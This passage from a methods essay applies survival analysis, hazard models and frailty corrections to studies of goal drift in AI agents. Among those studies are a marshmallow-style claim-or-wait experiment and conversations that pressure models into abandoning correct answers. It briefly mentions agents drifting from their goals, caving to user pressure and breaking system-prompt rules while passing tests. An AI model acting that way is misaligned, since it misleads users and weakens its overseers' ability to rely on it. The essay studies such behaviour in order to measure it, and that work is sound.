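For eight-turn conversations, with $n = 7$, this is 0.625, so the test checks whether the estimate is significantly below 0.625 instead of 1. With 100 conversations, it rejects the unit root if the estimate is below 0.56. That is roughly the average estimate when the true persistence is 0.9, so the test would detect such mean reversion about half the time. With 1,000 conversations, the threshold rises to 0.61, and the test would almost always detect the same mean reversion. Pooling can therefore make up for very short runs if the model is right.

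The test by Kyung So Im, Hashem Pesaran and Yongcheol Shin allows persistence to differ between runs. It fits the Dickey-Fuller regression to each run separately and averages the t-statistics. For random walks of 50 steps, Enders gives an expected t-statistic of −1.53 with a variance of 0.76. The average t-statistic over many such walks lies close to −1.53, so a smaller deviation is significant. With 25 runs, an average of −1.81 is low enough to reject the unit root at the 5 per cent level, whereas the threshold for a single run is −2.92.

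The rejection means only that at least one run is not a random walk. A memoryless run of 50 steps has a t-statistic of about −7. If 23 of the 25 runs are pure random walks and the other two are memoryless, the average t-statistic is about −1.98, which is low enough to reject the unit root at the 1 per cent level. Reporting this as "agents return to their goals" would be wrong for 92 per cent of the runs.

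The Harris-Tzavalis test has the same difficulty. If half of the eight-turn conversations are random walks and half are memoryless, with shocks of the same size, the pooled estimate is about 0.30, which is far below 0.625 and describes neither half. Testing each task separately, with enough runs per task, shows which tasks allow unlimited drift. Pooling also does not correct errors caused by noise or limits on the scale. These errors affect every run in the same direction, so a larger panel makes a false rejection more likely.

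Both tests assume that the runs are independent, but runs with the same scripted messages are not, because each message can move all of them at once. If the t-statistics of any two runs have a correlation of 0.2, the average over 100 runs is about as uncertain as an average over five independent ones, so a standard error that assumes independence would be far too small.

The usual remedy, which Enders describes, is to subtract the average over all runs at each step. In an example with eight countries' exchange rates, this changed the average t-statistic only slightly, from −2.44 to −2.50. Subtracting the average leaves part of any influence that affects some runs more than others, and it also removes any drift that all the runs share. If a long task slowly pulls every agent away from its goal along the same path, the adjusted scores will show only small fluctuations around that path, and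 the test may well indicate mean reversion. Adding more runs of the same script doesn't help, so researchers need several scripts and should resample whole scripts rather than single runs when they calculate the uncertainty.

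## What hitting times look like under each model

Unit-root tests use every score in a run, yet they can't recognise an absorbing state. Another approach is to record only when a run first drifts too far. The analyst chooses a threshold, and the hitting time $T$ is the first step at which the drift score reaches it. The survival curve $S(t)$ is the probability that a run has not reached the threshold by step $t$. The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance that it does so at step $t$, given that it has not done so before. A run that survives to step $t$ has avoided the threshold at every step along the way, so

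$$S(t) = (1-h(1))(1-h(2))\cdots(1-h(t)).$$

Terms such as "survive" come from medicine, where the event is often death. Here, an agent that doesn't survive has only crossed the threshold, and it may well keep working.

### Censored runs and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Runs that end before they cross are right-censored, meaning the hitting time is later than the last step by an unknown amount. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, describe two other kinds of censoring. Interval censoring occurs when the event falls somewhere between two observations, for example when a judge model scores only every tenth step. Left censoring occurs when the event happened at an unknown time before the first observation.

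Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way of handling right-censored data in 1958. At each step $t_j$ where at least one run crosses, the analyst counts the runs still at risk, $n_j$, and the runs that cross, $d_j$. The estimated survival curve is the product of the fractions that get through:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \frac{n_j-d_j}{n_j}.$$

Here is an invented example with five runs.

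| Step | Event | Runs at risk | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Run A crosses | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 6 | Run B finishes its task | 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | Run C crosses | 3 | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 15 | Run D crosses | 2 | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 20 | Run E reaches the step limit | 1 | 0.27 |

Run B counts as a survivor for the six steps it was at risk and then leaves the calculation. Treating it as a run that would never have crossed gives a final survival of 0.40, and leaving it out gives 0.25. With so few runs, the standard error of the final estimate is 0.23, so the curve is nearly useless after the first crossing. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting a curve off where fewer than five cases remain at risk, which here means right after step 4.

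The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the event, so that run B would have had the same risk after step 6 as the runs that continued. Agent logs can easily violate this assumption. If operators stop runs that are beginning to look bad, the runs closest to crossing disappear and the estimated survival is too high. If the agents that finish early are the least likely to drift, the estimate is too low.

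Selecting runs by what happened later causes a related problem. Tamborrino, Ditlevsen and Lansky (2014) warn in *Parameter inference from hitting times for perturbed Brownian motion* that a study restricted to subjects who received an intervention leaves out everyone who had the event before it. An analysis of runs that got a reminder at step 25 would likewise omit every agent that went wrong by step 24.

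The median hitting time is the step at which the survival curve falls to one half, and a short study may end before the curve falls that far. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies survival analysis to conversations of up to eight turns in which a user tries to make a language model contradict itself. High-risk conversations have a median of 4.1 to 4.6 turns, depending on the statistical model. The low-risk medians, reported as "7.8+" to "8.0+", are only lower bounds, so low-risk conversations might last twice as long as high-risk ones or much longer.

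### Random walks

Suppose a random walk starts a distance $b$ below the threshold and has steps of standard deviation $\sigma$. Once it has reached the threshold, it is equally likely to be above or below it at any later step. For every run above the threshold at step $t$, there is on average another that reached it and fell back. The chance of having crossed is therefore twice the chance of being above, which gives

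$$S(t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025), a physics thesis, derives an equivalent formula and points out an odd consequence. Every run crosses eventually, but the average hitting time is infinite, because very late crossings are too common. An average taken over the crossings in a log therefore depends heavily on how long the log is.

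The hazard starts at zero, since the walk needs time to cover the distance. It rises to a peak and then falls roughly as $1/(2t)$, because most of the surviving runs have wandered far from the threshold and few are about to cross.

If a score moves up or down by 0.02 at each step and the threshold is 0.20 above the start, then $b/\sigma = 10$ and the median hitting time is about 220 steps. The hazard peaks at 0.5 per cent near step 38 and falls to 0.05 per cent by step 880. An agent that instead jumps over the threshold with a fixed probability of 0.315 per cent per step has the same median. The table gives the share of runs that have not yet crossed.

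| Step | 20 | 50 | 100 | 220 | 440 | 880 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 97% | 84% | 68% | 50% | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Flat hazard | 94% | 85% | 73% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |

The two curves never differ by more than five percentage points before the median. They separate clearly only among the runs that survive longest, and a log that stops at step 100 censors all of those runs.

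This contrast requires a score that can move far away from the threshold, but most drift scores start close to their lower limit. For a walk that bounces off a floor and crosses a threshold at height $L$ above it, Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, give a late hazard of

$$\frac{\pi^2\sigma^2}{8L^2},$$

which is constant. If the walk in the example starts on a floor at zero, its hazard settles at 1.2 per cent and its median drops to about 76 steps. At four times the median, only 3 per cent of runs remain, fewer than the 6 per cent under a flat hazard. The random walk has lost its late survivors, and what still distinguishes it is the delay at the beginning. By step 10, fewer than 1 per cent of these walks have crossed, whereas a flat hazard with a median of 76 would have caught 9 per cent. Even short logs can reveal this difference, provided there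 are enough of them.

Now add a trend of $\mu$ per step towards the threshold and remove the floor. The hitting time then follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, with density

$$f(t) = \frac{b}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{(b-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right].$$

Tamborrino and colleagues give the mean hitting time with trend $\mu$ as $b/\mu$ and the variance as $b\sigma^2/\mu^3$. In the example, a weak trend of 0.002 per step, a tenth of the step size, lowers the mean from infinity to 100 steps, and fewer than one run in a thousand has still not hit the boundary at step 880.

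When the trend is away from the threshold, some runs never cross. With a trend of the same size in that direction, 86 per cent of runs would never cross, according to the formula that De Bin and Stikbakke (2022) use in *A boosting first-hitting-time model for survival analysis in high-dimensional settings*. They also show how to fit the distribution to censored data. Each run that crosses contributes its density $f(t)$ to the likelihood, and each censored run contributes $S(t)$.

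### Mean reversion and sudden jumps

With mean reversion, crossing takes an unusually large shock or several in a row, because the pull keeps undoing the progress. Giorgini, Moon and Wettlaufer (2020), in *Analytical Survival Analysis of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, study the continuous version. If the threshold is $k$ standard deviations above the typical level and $\theta$ is the strength of the pull, the average hitting time for a high threshold is about

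$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\theta k}\,e^{k^2/2}.$$

The hazard is then nearly constant after a short initial phase. Raising the threshold from three to four standard deviations makes the average wait about 25 times longer.

Giorgini and colleagues find that some runs that start near the threshold cross it almost at once, before the pull towards the typical level can take effect. By their formula, this happens in about 22 per cent of runs when the threshold is three standard deviations and the start is at 2.5. The remaining runs move back towards the typical level and then face the same low, constant hazard of crossing as other runs.

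Agent logs record separate steps, so the discrete-time version of the model matters more. *Martingales and first passage times of AR(1) sequences* (2007) gives conditions under which the chance of a long hitting time shrinks at least exponentially with its length. *Persistence of one-dimensional AR(1)-sequences* (2018) proves that it shrinks exactly exponentially, so the hazard settles at a constant. The proof requires extreme shocks to be rare enough, and agents that mostly make small changes but occasionally rewrite everything may not meet that condition.

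If an agent jumps suddenly into an absorbing state with a fixed chance $h$ per step, the hazard is constant from the first step and $S(t) = (1-h)^t$. Mean reversion with a high threshold gives the same curve after the initial phase. Hitting times can therefore be nearly identical for an agent that breaks permanently at random and one that reliably corrects itself but has a rare bad excursion.

### One process, three hazard shapes

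Aalen and Gjessing show that the same process can produce a rising or a falling hazard, depending on how far from the threshold it begins. The shape alone is therefore not enough to conclude that agents are wearing down (if it rises) or settling down after a difficult start (if it falls).

Their explanation relies on the quasi-stationary distribution, a fixed distribution that the positions of surviving runs often approach as other runs are absorbed. Once the survivors reach it, the hazard is constant. In one of their examples, a process moves among five states, with state 1 next to the absorbing state. It moves away from absorption at a rate of 1.5 and towards it at a rate of 1. In the quasi-stationary distribution, 3.7 per cent of survivors are in state 1 and 43 per cent are in state 5. Absorption happens only from state 1, at a rate of 1, so the hazard is 0.037.

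If every run starts in state 1, the hazard begins at 1 and falls towards 0.037 as the surviving runs spread to safer states. If every run starts in state 5, the hazard begins at 0 and rises. If every run starts in state 3, the hazard rises above its final value and then falls back to it.

Random walks with a trend behave in much the same way. The table gives the hazard per step, calculated from the inverse Gaussian formula, for a walk whose trend towards the threshold is a tenth of its step size. Only the starting distance, measured in step sizes, differs between rows.

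| Step | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 300 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 2 step sizes away | 10.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Start 10 step sizes away | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Start 30 step sizes away | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Someone who saw only the first 100 steps would report a falling, a humped and a rising hazard, and might wrongly attribute them to three different mechanisms. Aalen and Gjessing mention a similar case in medicine, where the death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply. A model in which some patients are frailer than others fits the data well, but a model in which all patients start close to death and the survivors move away from it could also fit them well.

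The hazard ratio between two groups is just as hard to interpret. At step 20, the runs that start 2 step sizes away have four times the hazard of those that start 10 away, but by step 300 the hazards are almost equal. Many standard regressions assume that a factor multiplies the hazard, or the odds, by the same amount at every step. This assumption is wrong if the factor changes the starting distance.

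### Hazards in 84,540 agent runs

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied these methods to agents in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or claim the smaller reward, which ended the episode. They ran eight models under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied, for example, the agent's persona (such as a child or a senior) and whether it could see what other agents did.

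The agent never claimed the reward early in 82 per cent of the 84,540 runs, so these runs are right-censored. The hazard of an early claim was 6.2 per cent at the first step and averaged about 0.7 per cent over the other 19. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median of about 17 steps among the agents that claimed early, but this conflicts with their average of 16.5 steps over all runs. The runs with no early claim contribute at least 15.7 steps to that average, so the early claims must have come at fewer than 5 steps on average.

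Such an early spike can come from a process that starts very close to the threshold or from a mixture of models and personas with different risks, but not from a random walk that starts many step sizes away. The mixture certainly contributes here, because the odds of claiming at a given step were 8.65 times as high with a child's persona as with an adult's. The regression behind that figure fits a single odds ratio to all steps. If the persona mainly changes how close to the threshold the agent starts, the true ratio could be much higher early on and much lower later.

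The researchers sort the models by the shape of their hazard. It spikes early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, has two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, and is nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The analysis of reasons for claiming includes only 15 GPT-4o mini cases, fewer than one per step. A hazard estimated from so few events would look flat on most plots whatever its true shape.

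### What the shape leaves open

Several processes in this section share each shape:

| Hazard over the observed steps | Processes that can produce it |
|---|---|
| Flat from the first step | Sudden jumps at a fixed rate; measurement noise without memory |
| Rises, then levels off | Walk with a floor; walk with a trend and a distant start; mean reversion from the typical level |
| Rises, then falls | Walk without a trend; walk with a trend and a moderately distant start |
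| Falls from the start | Any of the gradual processes with a start near the threshold; a mixture of tasks |

Even an analyst who knows that the process is a random walk with a trend can't recover all of its parameters from hitting times alone. Aalen and Gjessing point out that the inverse Gaussian distribution depends only on the ratios $b/\sigma$ and $\mu/\sigma$, so doubling the distance $b$, the trend $\mu$ and the step size $\sigma$ together leaves every hitting time unchanged.

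In medicine the underlying process is usually hidden, but an agent log contains the drift score itself, so we can compare the step size implied by the hitting times with the step size in the log. If a walk without a trend or a floor has a median hitting time of 220 steps for a threshold 0.20 above the start, its steps must have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If the one-step changes in the log have a standard deviation of 0.10 instead, such a walk would typically cross within about 9 steps. A median of 220 would then mean that something must be holding the score back, or that much of the change is measurement noise.

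Plots of single runs can also separate a gradual approach to the threshold from a jump, even when the survival curves are the same.

### Moving the threshold

Researchers have to choose how much drift counts as too much. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, records the first step at which each of six open models has a drift score above 0.20. Five cross that threshold. The sixth, which is the largest, has a score of 0.071 when the test stops after 500 steps, so it counts as not drifting. All six would have crossed a threshold of 0.05.

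The shape of the hazard also depends on the threshold, because moving the threshold changes the starting distance. In the table of starting distances, raising the threshold from 2 to 10 to 30 step sizes above the start changes the hazard from falling to humped to rising, even though the runs are the same. Anyone who reports a hazard shape should therefore repeat the analysis with several thresholds.

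The repetition is useful in itself, since the models differ in how quickly the wait grows. Doubling the distance to the threshold has these effects:

- For a walk without a trend or a floor, the median hitting time is four times as long.
- With a strong trend, it is about twice as long.
- Under mean reversion, going from two to four standard deviations makes the average wait roughly 200 times as long.
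- If the agent jumps far beyond both thresholds, nothing changes.

The last two differ so much that even rough estimates could distinguish a self-correcting agent from one that breaks suddenly, although both may have flat hazards. Censoring is again the difficulty, because a mean-reverting agent may never reach the higher threshold in any log of realistic length. If there were many crossings of the lower threshold, however, the absence of crossings at the higher one would still be evidence against sudden large jumps.

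Fernandez reports that the crossing step varied by less than 2 per cent within each model that crossed. Under a flat hazard, the standard deviation of the hitting time would be about as large as the mean, and for a walk without a trend it would be infinite. In a walk with a trend, a 2 per cent variation means the random steps add up to only about 2 per cent of the distance covered. Such a regular climb suggests a steady trend in the agents' behaviour or a score that accumulates by construction.

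### A crossing is not absorption

A survival curve never rises, so it makes any process look irreversible. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that the Kaplan-Meier method uses only the first event, so a patient who has heart attacks after 6 and 10 months counts once, at 6 months. Likewise, an agent that crosses the threshold at step 12 and returns to normal at step 13 has the same hitting time as one that crosses at step 12 and never recovers.

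After crossing the threshold, a random walk without a trend often falls back below it. A mean-reverting score usually falls back soon and may cross again much later. *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) states that, for high thresholds, the average time between such rare excursions is close to the average first hitting time.

Measurement noise can produce crossings when there is no drift. Suppose an agent's score varies around 0.10, with independent judging errors that have a standard deviation of 0.05. The score exceeds a threshold of 0.20 with a probability of 2.3 per cent at each step. Half of all runs will be counted as failures by step 30, and the flat hazard will look like absorption. Counting only crossings that last for two consecutive steps would raise the median hitting time to more than 1,000 steps and delay the detection of a real jump by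 just one step.

Fernandez uses a longer version of this rule. A crossing is transient if the score falls below the threshold again within a set window and persistent if it stays above for the whole window. A persistent crossing doesn't prove that the state is absorbing, because a slow random walk can easily stay above the threshold that long. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs scores from well after the crossing. The marshmallow experiment has no such scores because claiming the reward ended the episode, so nobody knows whether those agents would have gone back to waiting.

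## Why measured failure rates fall over time

The hazard across many runs can fall over time even if the risk in each run stays the same, so a falling hazard does not show that agents get safer the longer they run. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 10 per cent chance of failure at every step and the other half a 1 per cent chance. At the first step, the pooled hazard is the average of the two, 5.5 per cent. Runs on the riskier tasks tend to fail sooner, so most of the remaining runs are eventually on the safer tasks, and the pooled hazard falls towards 1 per cent.

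| Steps survived | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of surviving runs on risky tasks | 50% | 38% | 28% | 13% | 5% | 1% |
| Pooled hazard at the next step | 5.5% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

After 30 steps the pooled hazard has dropped by almost three quarters, although no task has become any safer.

### Frailty

Demographers have the same problem with death rates, and they call a lasting difference in risk between individuals "frailty". In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard built life tables that account for frailty. They concluded that standard tables underestimate how fast individuals age, because the frailest people die first and leave a healthier group behind.

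The pooled hazard has a simple formula if frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. Let the hazard on a task be $Z\lambda$, where the frailty $Z$ has mean 1 and variance $\theta$ across tasks. In continuous time, a run on that task survives to time $t$ with probability $e^{-Z\lambda t}$. Averaging over all tasks gives the survival curve, and its rate of decline gives the hazard:

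$$S(t) = (1+\theta\lambda t)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\theta\lambda t}.$$

The hazard starts at $\lambda$ and falls to half that at $t = 1/(\theta\lambda)$. Late in the log it is close to $1/(\theta t)$, which does not depend on $\lambda$. With $\theta = 2$ this is $1/(2t)$, the same as the late hazard of a random walk without a trend. Sudden failures can therefore look like diffusion when each task has its own fixed failure rate.

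*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many illusions of this kind. In one, 95 per cent of couples have a steadily rising risk of divorce and 5 per cent have none. The overall divorce rate rises, peaks and then falls, although no couple's risk falls.

Sorting can lower the pooled hazard but cannot raise it. In continuous time, the slope of the pooled hazard equals the average slope of the surviving runs' hazards minus the variance of those hazards, so if every task has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard can only fall or stay level. A rising pooled hazard is therefore evidence that risk rises on at least some tasks. A falling one is ambiguous because sorting alone can produce it.

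Vaupel and Yashin warn that randomised experiments have this problem too. Suppose a reminder halves the hazard on the risky tasks, from 10 to 5 per cent, and leaves it unchanged on the safe ones. After 30 steps, 48 per cent of the runs with the reminder have survived, against 39 per cent of those without it. Yet the pooled hazard is higher with the reminder, at 1.9 per cent against 1.5, because more of the runs on risky tasks are still going. An analyst who compared only the hazards at this stage would wrongly conclude that the reminder does harm.

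A survival curve alone can't separate falling risk from sorting, so economists have looked for other information that can. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) summarises their results. In 1982 Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder showed that observed differences between individuals can be enough to separate the two. Suppose one system prompt triples the hazard of another on every task. If all tasks are alike, the ratio of the pooled hazards stays at 3. If tasks differ, the riskier prompt eliminates runs on frail tasks sooner, and the ratio shrinks. In the gamma formula with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, it falls from 3 to 1.4 after 30 steps.

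This method fails if the prompt instead changes how close to the threshold the agents start. The hazards then converge even if all tasks are alike. Bo Honoré showed in 1993 that researchers need weaker assumptions if they observe each individual more than once. For agents, that means running the same task repeatedly.

### Success rates and task length

The best-known claims about falling risk in AI agents come from data on task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, has agents attempt software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate is 50%.

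Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life equal to its time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the task length for 80 per cent success is 0.32 times the length for 50 per cent. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

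Human success rates fell more slowly than this model predicts. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that take 12. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4 per cent. Ord gives 6.25 per cent, which understates the gap. He suggested that humans might be better at correcting their mistakes, but also that the curve mixes people of different ability. In a footnote, he added that the agents' curves could have a similar problem if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

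In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = \exp\!\left[-(t/s)^k\right],$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is smaller and rises if it is larger. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. At these values, doubling the task length lowers the hazard by 24 per cent for agents and 35 per cent for humans.

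The consistency across models convinced Ord, who wrote in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard and that their hazard falls as a task goes on. He remained unsure about the exact curve. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time. Ord doesn't return to his earlier footnote, although mixing tasks with different constant hazards would also give a $k$ below 1. The human value of $k$ is even harder to interpret because it comes from a mix of people as well as tasks.

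Jacob Hilton offered another explanation in reply to the constant-hazard model. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he suggests that long tasks are difficult because they are more likely to contain one very hard subtask. He represents a task by $n_T$ random numbers and a model by $n_M$ random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if it has the largest number of all, which happens with probability

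$$\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}.$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to the task's length $t$, this becomes $1/(1+t/h)$, where $h$ is the time horizon, which is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. In Hilton's refit of METR's data, the slopes for 14 AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, and the human slope was 0.56. He attributes the values slightly below 1 to noise in the task lengths.

Hilton's model compares the agent's ability with the hardest subtask and does not describe a process in time. If $1/(1+t/h)$ is nevertheless read as a survival curve, its hazard is $1/(h+t)$, which falls with $t$. This is the gamma formula with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/h$, so the curve fits a mixture of tasks with constant hazards as well as it fits a model without any hazard. Ord replied that it would be more natural for an agent to face a series of subtasks of varying difficulty. He described his own model as a null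 hypothesis that he expected others to beat.

None of these fits measures risk within a run. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's data contain a single human time for each task. This time is typically based on about four timed attempts, but for 29 per cent of tasks it is a value set by an expert. Each agent run has a single outcome, pass or fail, and the analysis ignores how long the agent took. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently.

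To turn success rates into hazards, we have to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. We can't test it with the data, because no task appears at two lengths. It looks doubtful, though, because Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI grows with human time across 228 tasks and found that it hardly grows between 2 and 30 minutes. Under the prefix assumption, this would mean that agents run almost no risk between the second and the thirtieth minute of any long task. More likely, the finding reflects which tasks METR included.

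Even under the prefix assumption, the curve does not determine whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Zhao proves that if frailty multiplies a Weibull hazard within each task, a log-logistic curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any within-task shape $k$ of at least $\beta$. A slope of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls ($k = 0.8$), stays constant ($k = 1$) or rises in proportion to time ($k = 2$). Likewise, Hamilton's estimates of around 0.6 imply only that the within-task shape is at least 0.6.

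Failing a task is also different from drifting away from a goal. An agent can fail to fix a bug while pursuing the right goal throughout, and it can pass every test after breaking a rule in its system prompt. So even a proven decline in task failures would not show that goal drift becomes less likely.

### The early spike in the claim-or-defer experiment

In their marshmallow test, Bogdanov and colleagues measured how the hazard of an early claim changed within a run. It fell from 6.2 per cent at the first step to an average of about 0.7 per cent afterwards.

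A mixture of runs with different but constant risks can reproduce these figures. Suppose 10 per cent of runs have a 58 per cent chance of claiming at every step and the other 90 per cent have a 0.44 per cent chance. Then 6.2 per cent of all runs claim at the first step and 17.6 per cent have claimed by the end, which matches what the researchers report.

The models in this experiment plausibly differ widely in risk. Of the 13,780 early claims whose stated reasons the researchers classified, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545 and GPT-4o mini made 15. If each model had an equal share of the runs, those counts would be 43 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's runs and 0.1 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. When the researchers removed the personas from the prompts, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. Sorting predicts both changes, but a persona such as a child could also cause a real burst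 of impatience at the start.

The failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peak a second time between steps 14 and 19. A mixture of constant hazards can't produce that peak, so risk probably did rise within some runs. The agents may have been reacting to the prompt, which told them at every step how many of the 20 minutes had passed, rather than to anything that had built up in their behaviour.

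Bogdanov and colleagues also found that later claims came with different reasons. Impulse or craving was cited in 42.6 per cent of explanations for claims in the first six steps but 16.0 per cent in the last six, when fatigue was more common. Sorting probably explains part of the shift, because agents with a child persona claimed early and cited impulse 53.8 per cent of the time, against 18.7 per cent for agents with a senior persona. But even if only seniors had been left at the end, the expected share would be 18.7 per cent, so differences between models or a real change over time must account for the rest.

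The researchers themselves noticed a survivor effect in the conditions where agents could see what their peers did. They tracked the share of peers that had already claimed, averaged over the agents still waiting. This share can only rise for any one agent, but the average sometimes fell because agents that saw many peers claim were more likely to claim and leave the sample.

The summary statistics in the paper don't quite agree. It reports 14,025 early claims and an early-claim rate of 17.6 per cent, but 14,025 out of 84,540 runs is 16.6 per cent. The two figures are probably weighted differently. The design has 512 cells, one for each combination of model and condition, with about 165 runs each. Some of the tables give averages over cells, which count every cell equally regardless of how many valid runs it has. This could also explain the impossibly high median of 17 steps among agents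 that claimed early. That figure would make sense as an average of the 512 cell medians if the many cells in which most agents never claimed counted as 19 or 20 steps.

A better analysis would estimate the hazard within each cell. All runs in a cell share the same model, persona and rules, so if the hazard still falls over time, differences between those conditions can't be the reason.

### Does accumulated change protect a conversation?

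Survivor effects are even more likely when a predictor grows with time. *Time-To-Inconsistency* analyses 36,951 conversation turns with nine models. Each conversation begins with a question that the model answers correctly. The user then sends up to eight messages that push the model to change its answer, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree. The first wrong answer counts as a failure.

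The researchers used text embeddings to measure how much each user message differed from the previous one, and summed these changes over the conversation. A large change at the current turn was associated with a much higher hazard (a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o), while a large cumulative total was associated with a lower hazard. They call accumulated change "genuinely protective" and suggest that models adapt to it. Both measures are computed from the user's messages, which come from eight fixed templates, so neither measures drift in the model's own behaviour.

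The cumulative total of changes between messages can only grow. A conversation that fails at turn 2 contains one change, and one that lasts all eight turns contains seven. If the sum stops when the model fails, surviving longer produces a larger total, so a larger total will appear to lengthen survival even if it has no effect.

To check their result, the researchers fitted an accelerated failure time model, which predicts how long a conversation lasts from summary values for the whole conversation. A higher cumulative total lengthened the predicted survival time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. But the paper doesn't specify whether the summary values stop at the failure. If they do, this check has the same flaw as the original result.

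The accuracy of the forecasts is another warning sign. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability, where lower is better and zero is perfect. The accelerated failure time models without interaction terms scored about 0.27 at turn 4, slightly worse than predicting 50 per cent every time, and between 0.000 and 0.062 at turn 8. A perfect score is implausible for a model that did no better than chance four turns earlier. The predictors may have contained information about how long each conversation lasted, or the calculation may have treated every conversation as over by turn 8, which would make the last forecast trivial.

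The researchers' Cox regression is a better test because it compares conversations that have reached the same turn and so have had the same number of changes. Sorting can still bias it. Suppose half of the questions are fragile, and the model fails on these 80 per cent of the time after a large change and 20 per cent after a small one. On the robust half, the corresponding rates are 8 and 2 per cent. At the first turn, conversations get large or small changes at random.

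| Change at the first turn | Fragile share among survivors | Hazard at the next turn, after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 10.1% |
| Large | 18% | 5.2% |

The earlier large change has no effect on the conversations that survive it, but it appears to halve the later risk because it removes more of the fragile ones. The researchers found that large changes are dangerous when they occur, so this sorting almost certainly happened in their data. The size of its effect depends on how much questions still differ after adjusting for subject, difficulty and model.

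Another result in the paper contradicts the claim that cumulative change protects models. The researchers define high-risk conversations as the quarter with the most cumulative change, and these failed much sooner than the low-risk ones. However, they may have actually grouped conversations by predicted risk, since the median survival times differ slightly between their statistical models.

The apparent protection is probably a survivor effect, at least in large part. A fairer predictor would be the total change across all eight planned messages, which is fixed before the model replies. Researchers could also ask the same question many times with the messages in random order and compare conversations that have the same current message but different histories.

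Sorting matters less if the aim is only to predict failures. The paper also describes an alarm based on the survival model, which warned in advance of 76 per cent of failing conversations and gave false alarms in 19 per cent of the others. Such an alarm can work even if past changes only show which questions are robust. It would work less well in practice if its predictors contained information from later turns.

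### Running the same task again

Repeated runs help because all runs of a task share its frailty. Suppose each task in the mixture with hazards of 10 and 1 per cent is run twice. If the first run lasts 30 steps, the task is probably a safe one, so the second run has an expected hazard of only 1.5 per cent at its first step. If instead all tasks are alike and the hazard really falls from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent within each run, the first run's survival gives no information about the second, which starts at 5.5 per cent.

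An analyst with step-by-step logs can make this comparison directly by taking the tasks on which one run lasted at least 30 steps and measuring the other runs' hazard at the first step. That hazard should be close to the late pooled hazard if sorting is the cause, and close to the early pooled hazard if risk really falls during a run. A value in between suggests that both are happening.

For pass/fail data, Zhao derives a similar test that uses task length. If a task has frailty $Z$ and a Weibull hazard, the probability that two independent runs both succeed is

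$$p^2 = \exp\!\left[-2Z(t/s)^k\right] = \exp\!\left[-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k\right].$$

Two successes on tasks of length $t$ are therefore as likely as one success on tasks $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard, larger for a falling hazard and smaller for a rising one. Averaging over tasks doesn't change the factor if long and short tasks have the same distribution of frailty.

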